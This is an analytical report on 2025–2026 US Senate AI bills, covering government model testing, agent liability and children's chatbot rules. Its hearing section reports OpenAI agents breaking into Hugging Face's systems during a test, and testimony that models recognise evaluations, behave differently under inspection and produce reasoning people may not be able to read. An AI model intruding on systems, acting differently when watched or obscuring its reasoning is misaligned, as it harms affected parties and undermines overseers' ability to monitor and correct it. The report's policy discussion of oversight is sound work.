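Ninety days is very little time to find enough people who can do the work, and the bill passes over the AI safety researchers already in the Commerce Department. The Energy Department has some of the world's fastest supercomputers and many scientists with security clearances, and it could use outside assessors. Amodei had warned in 2023 that a regulator without good measurements would be a rubber stamp. The programme would at least put measurement first, but if the department hired badly, it could produce reassuring reports for years before anyone noticed the problem.

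The last common objection is that rules would help China overtake the United States. This objection is weak against S. 2938, which imposes no waiting period and lets a company release a model that fails testing. The bill would also apply to foreign developers who release their systems in the United States, though it would be harder to fine a Chinese company that has posted its weights online for anyone to download.

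### The hearing on rogue AI

A year and a day after he and Blumenthal introduced the bill, Hawley held a hearing in his Homeland Security subcommittee on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Altman had declined to attend. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing page, *Rogue AI* (2026), lists among the witnesses Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research group, also testified.

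The incident changed what senators needed to ask about testing. Since 2023 they had mostly asked what companies did before releasing a product, but these agents caused damage inside the company's own testing programme. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published the day before the hearing, argued that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. If that is right, a power to block releases would not have prevented the break-in either.

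Hobbhahn proposed "embedded evaluation", in which independent researchers would get the same access as employees and test a model throughout its development, LaCasse reported. He also wanted stronger monitoring of models during training, testing and use. He asked Congress to preserve the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they act, so that people can read it and catch a model planning something it shouldn't.

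This last request may already be too late for some models. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, according to Liu. The year before, researchers had studied an OpenAI model whose reasoning was partly not in English and not fully understandable. Hobbhahn said nobody yet had a reliable technical solution.

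In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) illustrated how fast capabilities were growing with a task in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. This is good evidence that capabilities are growing quickly, but his claim that they are outpacing safety research also requires a measure of progress in safety research, which is much harder to find.

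This kind of testing is Apollo's business, so it stood to benefit from the recommendation. Soon afterwards, on 16 November, it announced a trial of the idea in which six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are to look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, during training and internal use as well as in tests. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers should be able to tell what the team was not allowed to see. This is serious outside checking, but it depends on OpenAI's consent and gives Apollo no power to stop anything.

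Painter focused on what the public gets to know. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he wrote that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems do. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, reported that Painter called for more public disclosure of what the most advanced models can do and of the incidents they cause. That request conflicts with S. 2938, under which the government would classify the testing.

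Kokotajlo thought OpenAI had given METR too little access and time. In his spoken testimony, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said the company had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had allowed it six days on the premises. He compared this to inspecting Jurassic Park after a worker's death without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He wanted Congress to make companies disclose to third parties their incident logs and how much computing power they devote to keeping models under control.

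Kokotajlo also told senators that OpenAI and Anthropic were each using around half of their computing power for AI research and development, aiming to automate the research. He guessed that they had an even chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. He recommended that the government reduce that share, for example to 10%, and let the companies use the rest to serve customers and study safety.

The proposal follows from his argument that, as models learn to recognise evaluations, their behaviour in them will soon reveal almost nothing about how they will behave elsewhere. If he is right, S. 2938 would produce reports with firm conclusions about models that had only been shown to behave well under inspection. But his alternative is hard to enforce, because a company could describe the same experiment as capability research or safety research, and an official would need to know a great deal about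 its work to object.

### The liability bill for AI agents

Hawley favored legal liability instead, as he had since 2023. The day before the hearing, he announced a bill on liability for AI agents, which LaCasse identified as the AI Agent Accountability Act, cosponsored by Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. According to Roll Call, it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to a company or user who deploys an agent to commit crimes.

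At the hearing, Hawley put the principle more simply, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." That goes further than his bill. To prove recklessness, a victim normally has to show that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Hawley's phrase describes strict liability, under which the victim only has to show that the product caused the harm.

Ohm recommended strict liability when AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. He told senators that existing law offered some ways to sue, including state negligence and product liability claims, but that courts would take a long time to work out how those laws apply. Criminal law was a worse fit because hacking offences usually require proof of intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent acts on its own.

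The Hugging Face break-in would probably fall outside Ohm's strict liability rule, since it injured nobody. LaCasse reported another proposal from Ohm that would fit it better, which was to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that people could sue AI developers and deployers for losses from an agent's cyberattack. Torney wanted safety testers protected from the same law. Congress could do both, but a careless expansion would give companies another way to threaten outsiders who probe their products.

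Liability applies after harm occurs, so it doesn't require testing or an outside check and doesn't block a release, but it might make testing matter more. If S. 2938 and the Hawley–Murphy bill both became law, a company that released a model after an unfavorable government report would find it hard to deny that it knew the risk. However, a victim would first have to obtain the report, and the testing behind it would be classified.

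It is unclear whether Hawley and Murphy have introduced the liability bill. Graham (2026) wrote on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that they had, but Roll Call and LaCasse described the bill that week as planned. Neither the committee nor the full Senate seems to have voted on it since.

### How senators split over China

The argument over China only partly followed party lines. Republicans Joni Ernst of Iowa and Rick Scott of Florida stressed staying competitive. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Ernst said, though she also wanted stronger safeguards. Gary Peters of Michigan, the full committee's senior Democrat, shared some of this worry. He said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place", because limits at home could put the country at a disadvantage if China had none.

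Gallego doubted the premise, asking why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents operate unchecked in an economy it controls so closely. It was a good question, but it doesn't quite answer Ernst's point, because China could tightly control what agents do inside the country and still develop more powerful models as fast as it can. According to LaCasse, Kokotajlo replied more directly that slowing the leading American companies would also slow China's most advanced work. This would be true to the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models, and less true of whatever they invent themselves.

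The senators also argued about a pause that neither of Hawley's bills contained. Blumenthal, who urged support for S. 2938 at the hearing, was asking for tests that would not delay a release at all. The China argument was really an objection to Kokotajlo's plan to shift computing power away from research.

Hawley, who disagreed with most of his party about regulation, was harder on the companies than on the technology. AI companies had asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which bars competitors from colluding, and he rejected the idea. One reason to grant an exemption is that rivals who agree to slow down together might otherwise break the law. Without one, the government would have to impose any general slowdown, so it matters more whether anyone in government has the power to do so.

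### Two proposals and no vote

Two easily confused Senate proposals on AI safety were in the news in September 2026. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to bring one of them, S. 2938, to a vote, almost a year after it was introduced. In their letter, quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, the senators cited the recent break-ins by AI agents and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly voiced their own fears the week before.

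The other proposal was a draft by John Thune, the majority leader, with Cruz and Klobuchar. Reuters learned of its terms from Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would put a duty of care on developers of the most capable models, legally obliging them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable catastrophes. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), negotiators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking such steps.

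The draft also dealt directly with the question that S. 2938 avoids. It would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. In return, it would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not agreed how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests, and Stan noted that they had published no text. Klobuchar insisted that developers would have to work with government experts to test their models. The draft was a surprising project for Cruz, who in May 2025 had called government guidance on best practices Orwellian.

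The table below lists the proposals, with a column for each testing demand. It includes the voluntary commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September, which President Trump called "morally binding".

| Proposal | Must the company test? | Does an outsider check? | Can anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitment, September 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary audits | No legal power |
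| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | No | Yes, the Department of Energy | Only if the developer refuses to take part |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | It must take reasonable steps against catastrophe | Yes in Klobuchar's version; the negotiators disagreed about who | Yes, subject to a court challenge |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | No | No | No |

Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill gained momentum and then stalled within three weeks. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far it should go. By 16 September, the window to act before the midterms had "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett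 and Gold, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September, the day of the White House signing, that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

Democrats did not all support Klobuchar's approach either. The senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

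To advance S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal also needed help from Cruz and Thune, who were writing a competing bill. Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, to which the Senate had referred S. 2938, and Thune, as Senate leader, decides what reaches the floor. Even a Senate vote would not have been enough that month, because House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week recess, and Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

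In early December 2026, S. 2938 still seems to be in the Commerce Committee without a markup, and the three negotiators do not seem to have introduced their draft. S. 2938 will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The draft has no formal status, so the negotiators could return to it in the next Congress. No federal law yet requires an AI company to let an outsider test a model before release, and no federal official has a general power to stop the release of a model that fails.

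## The bills on chatbots and children

Two other bills directly address the complaints of the families who testified in September 2025. Durbin announced the AI LEAD Act at the hearing, and he and Hawley introduced it 13 days later. It would leave AI companies to decide how to make their products safe, but let people sue them for damages in federal court if they fail. On 28 October 2025, Hawley, Blumenthal, Britt and three other senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for under-18s. It sets specific rules, but only government lawyers could enforce them.

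### The GUARD Act before and after the committee vote

As introduced, the *GUARD Act* (Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue; U.S. Senate, 2025) defined an AI chatbot as software that accepts open-ended input, adapts its replies to the context, and gives replies its developer has not fully determined in advance. The act exempted only software that can't go beyond a narrow purpose, such as a shop's bot that can only look up orders. It defined an AI companion as a chatbot that gives human-like replies and whose design encourages simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy.

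The first version required age checks for every chatbot, not just companions. On the day the law took effect, companies would have had to freeze all existing accounts until users proved their age with a government ID or another reliable method. Typing in a date of birth would not have been enough. Once a company knew a user was a minor, it could still have let them use chatbots that weren't companions.

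On 30 April 2026 the Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0, according to Townhall. It replaced the bill's whole text with a new version from Hawley. When Grassley reported the result to the Senate on 11 May, the *GUARD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) had 20 sponsors, including every senator who had attended the chatbot hearing except Klobuchar.

| Provision | October 2025 | April 2026 |
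|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age checks | Every chatbot | AI companions only |
| What makes a chatbot a companion | What its design encourages | How it behaves towards the user |
| Ways to prove age | Government ID or another reliable method | Also a credit card, or an ID-based age held by an app store or operating system |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start only |
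| Crime involving sexual content | Risking that a chatbot induces minors to engage in, describe or simulate sexually explicit conduct | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in such conduct, or erotically describes or shows it to them |
| Crime involving self-harm and violence | The chatbot encourages, promotes or coerces it, whatever the user's age | The chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors to do it |
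| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Attorney General's powers | Subpoenas, and any regulations needed to carry out the law | No subpoena power; regulations can't add new requirements |

A company commits either crime only if it knows what its chatbot does or recklessly disregards it. Both crimes carry a fine but no prison term.

To count as a companion under the new definition, a chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction. While doing so, it must also show lasting affection, take part in exchanges where the user discloses emotions, or keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or "social entity". Character.AI's characters clearly fit. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT might fit too, depending on how it talks to a particular user, and its maker could no longer avoid the definition by showing that it had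 designed the chatbot as a homework tool.

The ban applies only to users whom the age check identifies as minors, so it does not cover a 15-year-old who gets through with a parent's credit card. A company that used a reasonable age check would probably have complied with the law even though the teenager was using its companion.

The US Attorney General could seek civil penalties, court orders and restitution from companies that break the rules on age checks, notices and companions. A state attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation but could not collect penalties, and families could not sue. The US Attorney General works for the president, and Trump has urged restraint on AI regulation, as Roll Call noted in October. A law with strict rules and large fines could therefore have little effect while the administration chose not to enforce it.

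### What the AI LEAD Act would let families claim

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley argued for the AI LEAD Act by saying that parents can sue the maker when a defective toy car injures a child, and that AI should be no different. The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) declares AI systems to be products, which would settle a point that companies now contest in court. Individuals, alone or in a class action, could sue, as could state attorneys general and the US Attorney General. The bill's headings mention harm to businesses, but its list of who may sue doesn't include companies.

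A developer would be liable on any of four grounds:

- it designed the product without reasonable care;
- it gave inadequate instructions or warnings;
- the product did not live up to a specific promise about it;
- the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the user misused it in a foreseeable way.

A family suing over a careless design would have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". If they sued over a missing warning, they would have to show that the developer knew of the danger or should have foreseen it. A developer wouldn't have to warn users about obvious dangers, but the bill presumes that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18.

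The last ground is strict liability, so a developer could lose even if it had taken every possible care. The bill doesn't clearly say whether a family would still need to prove an alternative design on this ground, so judges would have to decide. The bill makes it easier to bring a case, but on all four grounds the family would still have to prove that the defect or broken promise was a "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning a sufficiently direct one. The chat logs don't contain evidence of that.

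The bill also bars terms of service that waive users' rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability, and makes such terms unenforceable. The $100 liability cap in Jane Doe's contract would be very hard to defend as reasonable for a boy in residential treatment. It is less certain that the bill would void the contract's arbitration clause, because the bill never mentions arbitration and the Supreme Court usually wants clear wording before it lets a law override arbitration agreements. In 2012, the Court enforced such an agreement even though a federal statute required companies to tell customers that they had a right to sue. Adding a sentence to the bill that names arbitration would remove the doubt.

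People would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For a child, the four years would start at 18. The law would also apply to harm from before it passed, if the lawsuit began afterwards. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that this raises concerns about due process and fairness. The legal risk seems modest, since the Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws doesn't cover ordinary damages and the bill explicitly covers earlier harm. The fairness objection is stronger, but companies can hardly have assumed that nobody would sue them, since families were already suing under state law.

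The definition of an AI system is a more serious drafting problem. It covers any software that uses "algorithmic or computational methods" to help make predictions or recommendations, which could include a satnav or a spam filter.

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley answer the worry about innovation by explaining that the bill doesn't prescribe any steps in developing AI. This is true, but it also means a company can't know in advance what will be enough to avoid liability. Even a company that obeyed every safety rule could lose a lawsuit. The bill's supporters include an association of trial lawyers and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents families in such cases, and both would gain work from it. The AI company Bria AI also supports it.

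### One teenager under both bills

Suppose a 15-year-old starts using a general chatbot for algebra in September. By December she is telling it every night that she feels worthless. It replies warmly and remembers what she told it the week before.

Under the first version of the GUARD Act, she would have had to prove her age before asking about algebra, which is difficult for a 15-year-old without a passport or driving licence. Under the committee's version, she could start straight away. Even while helping with algebra, the chatbot would have to tell her that it is not human. It would also have to say, at the start and at regular intervals, that it doesn't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that she should see a licensed professional for those.

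By December the chatbot probably counts as an AI companion, because it is simulating an emotional interaction and she is disclosing her feelings, in which case the company should have checked that she was an adult. The company could check every user's age from the start, train the chatbot to turn away emotional conversations with users whose age it hasn't checked, or try to detect when a conversation becomes emotional and lock her out. Locking her out on a bad night would cut her off abruptly, which Doe had warned against.

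The GUARD Act doesn't require chatbot companies to refer a suicidal child to a crisis line or alert the child's parents. This is the bill's most surprising omission, because responding properly to suicidal users is the safeguard with the strongest evidence.

Federal prosecutors could charge the company if its chatbot urged her to hurt herself, but they would have to prove that the company knew the chatbot did this to minors or recklessly ignored it. Internal warnings like the 377 flagged messages alleged in the Raine lawsuit would be important evidence. The fine would go to the government.

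Her family would need the AI LEAD Act to claim damages. They could argue that the safeguards weakened in long conversations and that an alert to parents was a reasonable alternative design. If the company had advertised the chatbot as safe for teenagers, they could also sue over that promise. The company would reply that she was already unhappy when she began confiding in the chatbot, and a court would have to decide how much the chatbot contributed. She could bring her own claim until she turned 22, or later if she took longer to discover the cause. If she had only become attached to the chatbot and neglected her friends, the claim would be much weaker, because the bill covers "distortion of a person's behavior" only where a reasonable person would find it highly offensive.

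The family would have a stronger case if Congress passed both bills. Under the AI LEAD Act, a product that violates a relevant safety law counts as defective for the risks that law is meant to reduce. If a court accepted the GUARD Act as such a law, the missing age check would establish the defect, and the family would only have to prove that the defect caused the harm.

### What happened to the witnesses' requests

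The table compares the main requests at the chatbot hearing with the AI LEAD Act and the committee's version of the GUARD Act.

| Request | Witness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No AI companions for under-18s | Torney | Taken up in the GUARD Act |
| Age verification that keeps under-18s off chatbots | Garcia | Altered: the GUARD Act keeps them off companions only |
| Reminders that a chatbot is not human | Prinstein | Altered: one notice per conversation |
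| No posing as a licensed professional | Prinstein | Taken up in the GUARD Act |
| Real penalties | Raine | Taken up in the GUARD Act |
| Liability for harm to children | Torney | Taken up in the AI LEAD Act, which also covers adults |
| Court instead of arbitration | Doe | Taken up in the AI LEAD Act, without using the word "arbitration" |
| No federal override of state laws | Torney | Mostly taken up: both bills leave stronger state protections in place |
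| Privacy protection by default | Prinstein | Altered: the GUARD Act protects only the data from age checks |
| Testing before release | All five | Left out as a duty, though careless testing could support a lawsuit under the AI LEAD Act |
| Outside certification; recalls | Doe | Left out |
| Publication of companies' research; reports of failures | Garcia; Torney | Left out |
| Money for research and AI lessons in schools | Prinstein | Left out |

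Most of what the bills leave out, including testing, would have given the senators information they badly needed. A ban or a fine is easier to write into a bill than a test for chatbots.

During the markup, the committee removed a protection for the 20-year-olds Raine was worried about. The original bill made it a crime to promote suicide to users of any age, but the committee limited the crime to minors. Under the amended bill, a company would commit no crime if its chatbot coerced an adult into suicide.

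### Objections to the GUARD Act

The free-speech objection depends on three claims. The first is that a chatbot's replies count as speech or that teenagers have a right to receive them. The second is that the law restricts the replies because of what they express. The third is that the government lacks a strong enough reason for the restriction or could protect children in a less restrictive way.

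Courts haven't settled the first claim, and in Garcia's case the judge provisionally rejected it. The second looks strong, since the bill singles out chatbots that express affection or discuss a user's feelings. The sponsors prepared for the third by stating in the bill that protecting children from AI companions is a "compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use in their strictest test. They also added a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down part of it.

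Supporters of age checks can cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify ages. But that law covers material children have no right to see, and most conversations with a companion aren't sexual. In 2011, the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The GUARD Act's criminal provision on sexual content therefore seems easier to defend than its ban on companions.

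Senator Richard Blumenthal gave a political answer. He told the committee that lobbyists would talk a lot about the First Amendment and urged colleagues to listen to the parents, according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved by Senate Judiciary*. "I'm done with 'trust us,'" he said of the companies. That is a good reason to regulate them, but it doesn't explain why this particular restriction is constitutional.

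The privacy objection is mainly about adults, whose ages companies would have to check to keep children out. The checks would create records that hackers could steal, and adults would lose their anonymity in the conversations where they may want it most. The sponsors address this in the text, which would require companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it when they send it, delete it when they no longer need it and never sell it. Companies also couldn't hire an age-checking firm from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

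These limits help, and restricting the checks to companions helps more. The bill requires companies to repeat the check "periodically", without saying how often, though The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that users would have to produce ID, biometric data or financial data every time they talked to a companion. The bill's rules can't eliminate the risk of a leak, because a company has to hold the data for at least a short time.

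Critics of the bill's definitions argue that it covers far more than companion chatbots and companies will block minors from ordinary tools to be safe. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) calls the definition of a companion ambiguous and warns of "overcautious companies". Hawley replied in committee that the bill doesn't ban chatbots and leaves companies free to offer suitable products to children. He called its approach "very modest" and said he had sometimes wanted to go further, as Duball reported in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

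Hawley is right that the bill allows a homework chatbot, but the fines could still discourage companies from offering one to minors. The bill treats each violation separately but leaves unclear whether each unchecked account counts as one. If it does, a company that failed to check 100,000 accounts could owe up to $25 billion. A cautious company might well shut out every teenager rather than risk its chatbot sounding too friendly. The committee could have made companies less likely to exclude teenagers by exempting general chatbots that meet a set standard for emotional conversations.

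The last objection is that even a correctly applied ban would take away something useful. EFF points out that parents couldn't give permission, and that users wrongly identified as children would have no right to appeal. The committee's version fixes neither problem. It treats a 17-year-old the same as a seven-year-old, whatever the parents think. The sponsors evidently believe that companions are too dangerous to leave to parents' judgment, and Doe's testimony gives that view some support, since the parental controls she had set didn't protect her son.

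Ambrose (2026) proposes an alternative to the GUARD Act in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help to fund. Parents could switch on a "child flag" when setting up a device, and apps would have to check for it and block age-restricted content. This would protect privacy better than the GUARD Act because no adult would need to show ID, but it would only help children whose parents used it. Ambrose accepts some regulation and wants policymakers to address conversations in which children mention suicide.

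### The Commerce Committee's bills

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a competing bill in April 2026 with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. As introduced, their CHATBOT Act limited chatbots for children under 13 rather than under 18 and required no age verification, according to The Daily Signal. It relied on family accounts that let parents read their children's chats and set time limits.

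The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 5 August 2026. In the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Cruz describes the bill as putting parents in charge. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account, and the safest settings would be on by default. Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or encouraging suicidal thoughts. They would also have to refer suicidal children to crisis services and notify the parents if the child is connected to a family account.

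The CHATBOT Act therefore has the crisis measures that the GUARD Act lacks. For the 15-year-old in the example, it would probably be more useful in December, as long as she could safely turn to her parents. It would not stop her from becoming attached to the chatbot. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told the committee that the bill raised "significant constitutional concerns", according to K-12 Dive. The bill may also lead to age checks, because a company can't ask for a parent's consent without knowing which users are teenagers.

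On the same day, the committee approved three other bills by voice vote:

- The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), from Blackburn and Blumenthal, would give social media, games, messaging and video services a duty of care towards children.
- The Youth AI Privacy Act, from Edward Markey of Massachusetts, would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long a chatbot can keep memories of their conversations. The committee removed the right of individuals to sue, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).
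- The Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act would order a study of AI toys, which Prinstein had warned about at the chatbot hearing, and a plan from two federal agencies.

In the argument over the Youth AI Privacy Act, Cruz wanted parents to be able to allow chatbots a longer memory because it helps with tasks such as learning a language. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory was a risk to children (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Both are right, but the benefit is hard to separate from the risk because the memory that helps with vocabulary also makes a chatbot seem more like a friend.

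KOSA is the oldest and most popular of these bills, with 76 Senate cosponsors on the day of the vote, but it has also drawn the most criticism. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Liu that the bill would let the government label protected speech as dangerous to minors. Markey worries that officials could use it against LGBTQ+ young people, as he explained in *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026).

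Cantwell answers that the bill holds companies responsible for how they design their products. That argument works well for a feature such as endless scrolling, which causes trouble whatever is on the screen, but less well for harms such as eating disorders and depression, which a platform would struggle to reduce without deciding which posts contribute to them.

Other senators have introduced chatbot bills. In September 2025, Jon Husted of Ohio proposed the *CHAT Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which also requires age verification. In June 2026, John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff of California introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). By August, Cruz listed both men among the sponsors of the CHATBOT Act. A July bill from Husted and Andy Kim would forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or have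 romantic exchanges with children, according to News 12 Westchester's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

### The House package and the position in December 2026

On 29 June 2026 the House voted 267 to 117 to pass the KIDS Act, which combines 12 earlier bills. It would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against certain harms to children, such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and to offer parental controls for AI chatbots, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The bill doesn't include KOSA's duty of care. A late compromise would let states keep or pass stricter laws.

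That compromise didn't win over KOSA's supporters. Before the House voted, Blumenthal had called the revised bill "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026)). Blackburn and Cantwell opposed it too. They had reason to be wary, because a company accused of harming a child could cite its "reasonable policies" as proof that it had done what Congress wanted. Free-speech groups thought the House bill went too far. Joe Mullin of the EFF argued that platforms would start checking ages to avoid liability, even though the bill didn't require it.

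Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported on 10 June that the White House was prepared to support KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws. Under this trade, parents would gain federal protections for their children but could lose state rules that go further.

| Bill | Furthest stage by early December 2026 |
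|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Judiciary Committee, 22–0, 30 April; on the Senate's calendar since 11 May |
| AI LEAD Act | Referred to the Judiciary Committee in September 2025 |
| KOSA, CHATBOT Act, Youth AI Privacy Act, AI toys bill | Commerce Committee, voice votes, 5 August |
| KIDS Act | Passed the House on 29 June |

None of these bills has become law, and the full Senate does not seem to have voted on any of them. On the day the committee voted on the GUARD Act, Britt urged leaders of both parties to move it quickly (*U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version that day, but the House does not seem to have acted on it.

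The Senate passed an earlier version of KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House. Senators from both parties want a law on children and technology, but they haven't agreed with the House on how strict it should be, or with the White House on what should happen to state laws.

All of the bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Hawley can reintroduce the GUARD Act with Blumenthal, but he will need a new Democratic partner for the AI LEAD Act, because Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

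## How much the hearings changed

Near the end of the chatbot hearing, Peter Welch told the parents that they were having an impact. Over the next six weeks, OpenAI launched parental controls, California enacted a law on companion chatbots, and Character.AI decided to stop minors from chatting freely with its characters. But the companies were also facing lawsuits, press investigations, state attorneys general and a federal agency, so the timing alone doesn't show that the hearing caused any of these changes.

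The timing of each step and the reason the company or official gave for it help show whether the hearing prompted it, but neither is conclusive. A company may act early because it expects trouble, and it has little reason to admit that a senator pressured it into acting. The dates can still rule out some explanations. Under the committee's seven-day notice rule, the hearing should have been public by 9 September 2025. A company that acted earlier could have been reacting to Hawley's investigation, which he opened on 15 August, but not to the announcement of a hearing.

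| Date | Step | Reason given | Under way before the hearing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2025 | Reuters reveals Meta's chatbot guidelines; Meta withdraws some passages | The passages were mistaken | Yes |
| 26 August | The Raines sue OpenAI, which promises parental controls the same day | People were using ChatGPT in acute crises | Yes |
| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sends orders to seven companies | To learn how they test chatbots and protect children | Yes |
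| 16 September, morning | Altman publishes his post on teenagers | For minors, safety should come before privacy and freedom | Partly |
| 16 September, afternoon | The chatbot hearing | To expose harm to children | – |
| 29 September | OpenAI launches parental controls | To help families set limits | Yes |
| 13 October | California's governor signs SB 243 | Unregulated technology had harmed young people | Yes |
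| 29 October | Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s | News reports and questions from regulators | Not publicly |
| 14 October 2026 | The FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible breaches of consumer protection law | No, a separate investigation |

### What moved the companies

OpenAI's parental controls are the easiest case to judge. The hearing can't have caused the plan, because OpenAI had already announced it on 2 September, promising the controls within a month. It released them on schedule on 29 September. Keesing and Sunderland, writing the day before the hearing, linked the plan to the Raine lawsuit. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* did too, and also suggested that companies might be tightening their rules to ward off federal regulation.

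When OpenAI launched the controls, it said that Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had helped inform its approach. The two attorneys general had written to the company about children's safety on 5 September. They had more leverage than any senator because OpenAI wanted to restructure as a more conventional business and could hardly do so over their objections.

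Altman's post on the morning of the hearing is stronger evidence of the hearing's influence. Hawley remarked that it "just coincidentally came out this morning", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Altman went beyond the earlier promises, writing that OpenAI would estimate users' ages, treat them as minors when in doubt, and try to contact a suicidal teenager's parents, or the authorities if the danger was imminent. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted reporters to have its answer before they heard the parents. But a company doesn't design an age-estimation system in a week, so the hearing probably affected the date of the announcement more than the decision. OpenAI began rolling the system out widely in January 2026.

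The best evidence of pressure on a company comes from Character.AI. Before the hearing, it had responded to criticism with a separate model for teenagers and activity reports for parents, but had given no public sign that it would ban teenagers from open-ended chat. It announced that ban on 29 October, one day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would have required much the same. The company first limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day, and the ban took full effect by 25 November.

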